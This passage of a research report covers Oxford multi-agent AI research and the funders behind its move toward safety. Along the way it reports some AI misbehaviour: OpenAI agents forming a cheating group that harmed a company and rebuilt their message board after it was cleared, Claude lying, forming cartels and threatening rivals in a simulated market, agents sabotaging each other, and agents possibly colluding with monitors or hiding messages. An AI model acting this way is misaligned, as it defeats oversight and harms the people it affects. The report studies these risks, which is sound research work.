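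The foundation cautions that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for the test and had used models that were less likely to refuse cyberattacks. It adds that agents that found the group had probably already been looking for a way to cheat, so the group may have encouraged their behaviour without causing it. The foundation's William Anderson argues that rogue groups will tend to have ambitious goals because an agent with a large goal has more reason to recruit others, but the group in OpenAI's test was only trying to get the answers.

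For a group of agents to cause a catastrophe, many of them would probably have to fail together, while controlling something important, and faster than people could stop them. The 2026 studies are fairly strong evidence that agents can fail together, but there is less evidence for the other two conditions. The OpenAI agents did harm a real company, and when OpenAI cleared their message board without noticing what it was, the agents set it up again. That suggests a group could be hard to stop, but it is only one case, and the usual monitoring was turned off.

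The new work bears on catastrophic risk, though mostly indirectly. It identifies weaknesses that would matter a great deal if companies or governments gave groups of agents control of weapons, power grids or financial markets, but it cannot show how likely a catastrophe is.

### Did any Oxford method help?

Researchers with Oxford ties had predicted the general pattern, beginning with the warning about groups of agents in *Foundational Challenges*. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues predicted that responsibility would diffuse among AI agents as it does among human bystanders. But an author at the University of Toronto led the section containing that prediction, so it is weak evidence of foresight at Oxford in particular. In May 2025, six months before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* described attacks of that kind.

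These warnings described kinds of failure, but none predicted that a team would miss far more sepsis cases with one model than with another, or that accepting a single cheat would change most agents' behaviour.

Oxford's learning methods had little to do with the remedies. Srinivasan and colleagues appointed a safety lead and wrote a document, Paliskara and colleagues gave clearer instructions and made agents read their messages, and Vaid used early warnings. A good manager might have suggested all of these. None of the three teams trained agents with QMIX, other-play or opponent shaping. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that opponent shaping had not yet carried over significantly to language-model agents. The later experiments in London and Montreal used only simple games.

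The safety document resembles the shared text of principles that Foerster's group gave its agents, and the warnings in Vaid's experiments are like the active "vaccine" against malicious instructions. It would be easy to test whether such a vaccine also stops cheating from spreading.

The older theory helps explain the results. The coordinator in *Worse Together* sees every request and controls every action, so it faces a single-agent problem. Separate agents each see only part of the situation, as in a Dec-POMDP, but they lack the shared goal that a Dec-POMDP assumes. MARL researchers usually respond by training the whole team together, which is hard when the agents belong to different people.

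### Would aligning each agent be enough?

Someone who shares Christiano's priorities could argue that these group failures are really alignment failures in individual models. Opus 5.5 didn't copy its teammates' cheats, so a network of only such agents would have had no cheating to spread. If developers made every model that reliable, much of the problem Vaid studied would disappear.

This argument is good for cheating but weaker for the sepsis task. In that task, the single agent and the team ran on the same model, which had already been through alignment training, and the team still took more risk. Developers could reply that the training was incomplete, and that a well-aligned agent should care about the finished program as well as its own part. They could perhaps train for that, though an agent that readily steps outside its assigned task can also be dangerous. They would also have to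 train and test agents in groups to know whether the training had worked, which is what multi-agent safety researchers are asking for.

Better alignment helps even less when agents serve people who want different things, which is the "horizontal" problem in the Cooperative AI agenda. An agent that perfectly served its own researcher would still have had to compete with the other agents for the shared computing budget. Aligned agents might help their users negotiate, as Christiano suggested, but someone has to build and test that ability too.

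The risk also depends on how many operations AI systems perform. Critch calculated that if they perform a million, being even 55% sure that none causes a disaster requires about 99.99994% confidence in each one, since 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55. This calculation treats the operations as independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Failures might therefore occur on fewer occasions, but many copies could fail at once. Testing a single copy a few thousand times would reveal little about the risk of very rare failures or of many copies failing together.

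### Who benefits when agents cooperate?

The second objection is Critch's own worry that research on cooperation may make AI systems better at working against people. The German petrol stations are a mild example, since higher margins for the sellers meant higher prices for drivers. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, agents in the Hugging Face case used methods that others had shared, and might have failed without them. OpenAI believes that training agents to take direction from other agents made them more willing to go along with the group.

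Cooperation between AI systems could also weaken safety measures. Several proposals for controlling powerful AI use one system to check another, and depend on the two not colluding. An agent that is good at inferring its partners' goals might be able to collude with a monitor it had never encountered before. Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of how well such schemes would withstand collusion.

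Teaching agents to resist pressure has its own dangers. The foundation reports that Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated market after Anthropic trained it to withstand hostile agents and do well in business. Anthropic removed this training from a later model, and the behaviour disappeared.

Defenders of the research can reply that agents will interact whether or not anyone studies cooperation, and that less cooperative agents are not necessarily safer. When Anthropic had Claude agents work on the same codebase with slightly different goals, they often ended up sabotaging one another's work. An agent that can make binding commitments could use them to threaten others, but could also use them to credibly refuse to give in to threats.

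The reply is strongest for research that both improves and limits what agents can do together. Off-belief learning might do this by discouraging private codes, though no one seems to have shown that it works for language models. Zero-shot coordination is harder to defend this way because the method doesn't restrict what the agents work together on.

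## How much did funders shape the change?

Critch thought MARL researchers would become more civic-minded only if arguments like his changed their minds. Funders can also change what researchers do by choosing which subjects to pay for. If money drew Oxford's researchers towards safety, it should usually have arrived before their first papers on each new subject. In most cases it arrived afterwards, although it allowed more people to join the work.

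### Who paid for StarCraft

In 2019 the researchers who built the StarCraft benchmark thanked both public funders and companies. The public funders included the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, the US National Institutes of Health, and Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). One EPSRC grant was joint with MURI, a university research programme of the US Department of Defense. The researchers also thanked Microsoft, a graduate scholarship scheme run by Oxford and Google DeepMind, and Free the Drones, a project under Denmark's innovation fund. Oracle and Nvidia gave them cloud computing credits.

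The researchers did not say how much each funder had given, or what for. The National Institutes of Health fund medical research and have no obvious interest in StarCraft, so some of the grants probably supported particular people or wider projects. No funder on the list specialised in AI safety, so the researchers evidently didn't need a safety argument to get this work funded.

### A funder for Cooperative AI

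In May 2021, five months after the Cooperative AI agenda appeared, a commentary in *Nature* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation started with a $15 million pledge from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. On the foundation's first website, the nonprofit gave its aim as improving the quality of life of future generations. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures, the name used in the foundation's 2026 job advertisement for a chief executive officer.

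The Cooperative AI Foundation had close ties to the people who wrote the agenda. Its five prospective trustees included Allan Dafoe, the lead author, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Thore Graepel, one of Dafoe's co-authors, joined the board in 2025. None of the original five came from Oxford's MARL groups.

According to its *Announcements*, the Cooperative AI Foundation made its first major grant, of $500,000, to a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that studies the game theory of advanced AI agents, and the Swiss nonprofit added $3 million. The laboratory's head, Vincent Conitzer, also had an Oxford affiliation. The foundation then promised $200,000 to support Christian Schroeder de Witt, who was about to join Foerster's new lab.

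The foundation described Schroeder de Witt's work as mainly deep MARL and human-AI interaction, and said he was leading research that combined simulated agents, statistics and climate policy. It did not mention security. He had a sustained interest in climate, and the Foresight Institute records that he won a prize in 2019 for an idea about solar geoengineering and multi-agent learning.

In its later list of grants, the Cooperative AI Foundation gives the amount as £166,370 for 2021 to 2023, or $200,000 at about $1.20 to the pound. It says the money helped FLAIR grow faster by adding its first postdoc, and describes the lab's subject as agents that take account of how others learn, and perhaps influence it, to cooperate better. The foundation last updated the list in December 2024, a year after Schroeder de Witt had helped organise a workshop on multi-agent security, but the entry still did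 not mention multi-agent security. The foundation may simply have kept the original description.

That description fits opponent shaping best. M-FOS, the 2022 method that learned to extort its partner, is the clearest case of the foundation's money supporting an Oxford result in Cooperative AI. The paper's acknowledgements list the foundation as Schroeder de Witt's sponsor, and in October 2022 the foundation published a post about the method, *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*.

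Oxford received only roughly 7% of the money from the 12 grants on the Cooperative AI Foundation's December 2024 list, which add up to about $3.1 million. By July 2025 the foundation had published five more grants, none to Oxford, and had four still to publish.

### What the foundation prefers

The Cooperative AI Foundation set out its preferences in more detail in *Research Grants 2025*. It held that the most important failures of cooperation occur when agents have different objectives, so it was "significantly less likely" to rate work in the fully cooperative setting highly for impact. It would generally not consider research on aligning one AI agent with one person. It also preferred work that could benefit society on a very large scale to narrower applications, such as coordination between self-driving cars.

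These rules would have put much of Oxford's best-known work at a disadvantage. The StarCraft and Hanabi benchmarks are fully cooperative, and Hu and colleagues had used the example of cars from different manufacturers to introduce zero-shot coordination.

The foundation does support research on how agents work with unfamiliar partners when their interests conflict. It gave Eugene Vinitsky of New York University $150,974 to study how agents can adapt quickly to new teams. He planned to test whether they could form stable coalitions with strangers in Welfare Diplomacy, a game of alliances, without letting others exploit them. A researcher in Foerster's lab who wanted the foundation's money could have made a similar move from Hanabi to a mixed-motive game.

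Foerster's lab continued to work on the fully cooperative setting, though. It published the Hanabi challenge with human-like partners in 2025 and the study of zero-shot coordination among language-model agents in 2026. The foundation's preference may have encouraged other projects, but it did not stop these. Foerster could ignore it because he had a much larger European grant for coordination between people and AI.

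The Cooperative AI Foundation has also supported Oxford students. It chose 16 fellows from 177 applicants, according to its *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. Two of the fellows, Julia Karbing and Sumeet Motwani, were Oxford students of Torr and Schroeder de Witt. Karbing, whose background is in economics and philosophy, was studying multi-agent security and deception.

The following year, 240 people applied for 14 places, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. Two of Foerster's students, Alistair Letcher and Shashank Reddy Chirra, won places. Letcher wrote in his profile that aligning AI with humanity is less pressing than aligning the owners of AI with everyone else. Chirra described his subject as cooperation among agents with mixed objectives. Later that year he co-wrote the lab's paper on zero-shot coordination, so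 even a fellow could work on a subject the foundation ranks lower.

Most of the Cooperative AI Foundation's PhD fellows receive too little to live on. Its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing, with no help towards fees or living costs. The highest-ranked applicants of 2026, however, can get up to $40,000 a year for up to three years. Fellows must keep their research focused on cooperative AI to renew. A student whose university already covers living costs might gladly accept that condition, but would be unlikely to change subject for $7,600.

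### People on both sides

In December 2023 Lewis Hammond was finishing his Oxford doctorate while directing the foundation's research. He had already been its contact for enquiries when it announced Schroeder de Witt's grant, and he was still its research director in September 2026 (Fernández Ashman, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, 2026).

Hammond had also worked with Schroeder de Witt, Motwani and Torr to write the 2024 paper on secret collusion. He signed the foundation's January 2025 announcement of Motwani's fellowship. Another of that year's fellows, Chandler Smith, was the foundation's research engineer. Smith is now an Oxford doctoral student of Torr and Schroeder de Witt, holds a scholarship from the foundation and works for it as a research analyst, according to the Foresight Institute's *Chandler Smith*.

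The foundation lets its advisers, affiliates and contractors apply for research grants, but external reviewers then play an important role in the assessment. For the 2025 fellowships, both its own staff and outside experts reviewed applications. The foundation does not tell grant applicants who reviewed their applications. Anonymous review is normal in science, but it means outsiders can't tell whether Hammond took any part in choosing his co-author.

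These overlaps make it hard to treat the funder as an outside influence on Oxford. An Oxford student helped run the foundation from its early days, and he may have influenced what it valued at least as much as the foundation influenced his colleagues.

### Bigger grants from other funders

The largest awards to Oxford's multi-agent researchers came from funders with no special commitment to Cooperative AI. The University of Oxford announced Foerster's European grant, Schroeder de Witt's three fellowships and the new BOLD lab. St Anne's College announced an award from Amazon. In this table, a dash means that the official announcement gave no sum for the individual award:

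| Year | Recipient | Funder | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Foerster and Schroeder de Witt | Cooperative AI Foundation | £166,370 | Learning among agents that affect one another |
| 2023 | Foerster | European Research Council | €2.3 million | Coordination between people and AI |
| 2023 | Foerster and three students | Amazon | – | Better language models |
| 2025 | Schroeder de Witt | Royal Academy of Engineering | – | Security against AI-driven threats |
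| 2025 | Schroeder de Witt | Schmidt Sciences | – | Concealed threats from AI agents |
| 2026 | Schroeder de Witt | EPSRC | About £2.3 million | Trustworthy multi-agent AI |
| 2026 | BOLD, led by Foerster | EPSRC | About £8 million at first | New ways for AI to learn |

The European grant lasts five years. The University of Oxford said that Foerster's earlier research on zero-shot coordination had laid the foundation for it, and suggested uses in traffic, warehouses and service work. Britain's place in the European research programme was uncertain for a time, and the university explained that the British government would pay the same amount if the two sides did not agree in time. This is probably why the Decrypto paper credits a British grant that the European Research Council had originally selected.

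Amazon's award went to Foerster and his students Jonathan Cook, Eltayeb Ahmed and Thomas Foster for a project to improve language models. According to St Anne's College, the award programme offers flexible funds and cloud computing credit for research that fits Amazon's commercial aims. It did not present the project as safety research.

Schroeder de Witt's fellowships are explicitly about security. Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering supports his work on detecting deepfakes, misleading uses of real material and hidden messages. The academy's *Research Fellowships 2025* lists the software company Adobe, the BBC, the Swiss defence agency Armasuisse and the "UK Intelligence Community" among his partners. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineering researcher honoured with Royal Academy of Engineering Fellowship* names the first three but not the intelligence services.

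The second fellowship is from AI2050, a programme of Schmidt Sciences, the nonprofit founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. He will use it to study how agents might hide abilities, exchange secret messages or carry out undetectable attacks. The 28 academics chosen in 2025 share more than $18 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship*.

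Philip Torr won a senior fellowship in the same round, for an AI system that would help historians weigh evidence and test competing explanations. He called it his dream project. If Schmidt Sciences had wanted only safety research from Oxford, Torr would have been an obvious person to ask, because his group counts AI safety among its main subjects.

The EPSRC fellowship is the largest of the three. Its title, "Foundations of Systemic Alignment and Introspection for Trustworthy Multi-Agent AI", includes the AI safety term "alignment", but EPSRC is a general science funder and did not reserve the money for safety. The other winner, James Kwan, received just over £2.1 million to turn waste carbon dioxide into useful chemicals, according to the University of Oxford's *Two EPSRC Open Fellowships awarded to Oxford engineers*.

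Schroeder de Witt has raised more than £3.5 million as sole lead researcher, according to the University of Oxford. About two-thirds of that appears to be the EPSRC fellowship. Schmidt Sciences also names the Foresight Institute and Open Philanthropy among his funders. Open Philanthropy has long been a major donor to AI safety. It funds a postdoc, contracted to the end of 2027, to attack systems of interacting agents and develop defences, according to the University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in AI + Security* (2026). His funding therefore includes specialist safety money, though the size of Open Philanthropy's grant is not public.

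Foerster's largest award, for the BOLD lab, has little to do with safety. BOLD and another lab, led from University College London, will share up to £60 million over six years. UKRI, the public body that includes EPSRC, planned to give each lab about £8 million at first and to decide on the rest after an assessment in autumn 2026. BOLD's initial sum, which three universities share, is nearly 50 times the Cooperative AI Foundation's grant to FLAIR.

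The government wants AI that is cheaper to build and less dependent on foreign companies. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026), Foerster speaks of AI that is "better aligned with human needs", but the main promises are new training methods, open software and wider use across the economy. The lab plans to recruit 12 fellows and 18 doctoral students in its first phase. Foerster and Whiteson could still attract substantial funding in 2026 without making safety their main subject, as the StarCraft researchers had before 2019.

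### Ten million dollars for groups of agents

In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, offered up to $10 million for work on multi-agent safety, with support from Google's charitable arm. That is about three times the total value of the grants on the foundation's December 2024 list.

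The money is for research on agents that belong to different people or companies. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* lists four areas:

- realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces;
- the behaviour of large networks of agents, including sudden changes and failures;
- systems for checking agents' identities, reputations and commitments;
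- ways to monitor groups of agents and limit the harm they do.

Researchers could ask for up to $300,000, or between $300,000 and $1 million, for projects lasting one or two years. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, reviewers would consider whether companies were likely to solve the problem without charitable money.

The same document lists three earlier works as inspirations for the fund: *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the report that Hammond led in 2025; a Google DeepMind paper on powerful abilities arising in networks of weaker systems; and an ARIA programme on trustworthy agreements between agents. Hammond also signed the foundation's announcement of the fund. In this case, researchers described a set of risks, and the money came 16 months later.

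Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) said the funding results would come in autumn 2026. No winners had been announced on the Cooperative AI Foundation's blog by 9 September, and no award to an Oxford group appears to be public. The fund cannot explain any change before 2026, but it could affect later changes because it gives MARL researchers seeking $1 million a good reason to write proposals about safety.

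### Which came first?

The next table compares the first relevant work by Oxford's researchers, including what they did while working elsewhere, with the first known award aimed at the same subject:

| Subject | First work | First award aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing how other agents learn | LOLA, 2017 | Cooperative AI Foundation, 2021 |
| Working with unfamiliar partners | Other-play, 2020 | European Research Council, 2023 |
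| Hidden messages | Papers of 2022 and 2023 | Royal Academy of Engineering and Schmidt Sciences, 2025 |
| Security of interacting agents | Workshop in 2023, paper on secret collusion in 2024 | The same two fellowships, 2025 |
| Language models | Several papers from 2024 | Amazon, 2023 |

Neither award can have started the line of research it supported. LOLA appeared four years before the foundation existed, and Other-play appeared three years before the European grant, while Foerster was still at Facebook.

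The case that funders shaped the research is stronger for the work on hidden messages. The foundation's grant supported Schroeder de Witt from 2021 to 2023, when he helped write the papers on communicating through actions and on undetectable messages. Without that support he might have left Oxford or spent more time on climate policy. But the foundation had described him as a MARL researcher with an interest in climate, so it is unlikely to have funded him to study hidden messages. The grant gave him time for research, and he seems to have chosen the subject himself.

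Success probably encouraged him to continue. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the science magazine *Quanta* included his work on undetectable messages among the biggest computer science discoveries of 2023. The workshop on multi-agent security took place that December. He visited Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, in February 2024, so closer contact with the safety community may have come after the move began.

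He published the first version of *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* in May 2025. The Royal Academy of Engineering then described his fellowship as founding a new discipline of multi-agent security, adopting the name he had used for his field since 2023.

Language models are the only subject on which an award may have come before the research. Amazon's prize is for 2023, and Foerster's circle moved into language models with papers from 2024 onward. However, the students who shared the prize did not lead those papers, and *Rainbow Teaming*, which searches for prompts that make models misbehave, came mostly from Meta. Amazon also wanted better models rather than safer ones.

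### Backing people who were already moving

The order of papers and grants is weaker evidence about funders' influence than it seems, because most funders want to see that an applicant can do the work. Schmidt Sciences chose Schroeder de Witt partly for his result on undetectable messages, and another Schmidt organisation had already selected him in 2022 as a promising young strategist. Motwani had co-written the paper on secret collusion before he won his fellowship. When funders select people this way, papers will nearly always come before grants, even in fields where money has a great deal of influence.

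Researchers can also respond to money they don't yet have. Readers of *Nature* could have learned in May 2021 that $15 million was available for Cooperative AI. A researcher might reasonably have started a project in 2022 to become a stronger applicant in 2025. There is no direct evidence that anyone at Oxford did this, but a list of awards and papers wouldn't show it if they had.

The foundation tries not to fund work that would soon happen anyway, but admits that this is hard to judge. If it judged well, its grants caused research that nobody else would have done. However, it cannot observe what successful applicants would have done without the money.

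Lists of grants also leave out company salaries, which may have mattered more. Foerster and his co-authors did much of their work, from LOLA to *Rainbow Teaming*, while at OpenAI, DeepMind or Facebook (now Meta). These companies decided what their researchers could work on, and they rarely publish what a project cost. An account based only on charities and research councils will therefore understate the influence of industry.

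Funders most clearly affected the size of the work. In 2021 the Cooperative AI Foundation paid for one postdoc, who joined a MARL lab. By 2026 Schroeder de Witt had his own lab, and the university expected his fellowships to pay for four postdocs in the safety and security of AI agents. The Schmidt money funds one of these jobs for two years, to develop the theory of security for such agents, according to an advertisement by the University of Oxford (2026). Whoever is hired will work full-time on security from the start, even if they trained in another field.

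The foundation could test its own influence better than outsiders can, by comparing what its fellows and its rejected applicants went on to study. It received 417 fellowship applications for 2025 and 2026 and awarded 30 places. If the rejected applicants studied the same questions as the fellows, the money probably made little difference to the choice of subject. If many of them moved to other fields, that would suggest funding mattered more.
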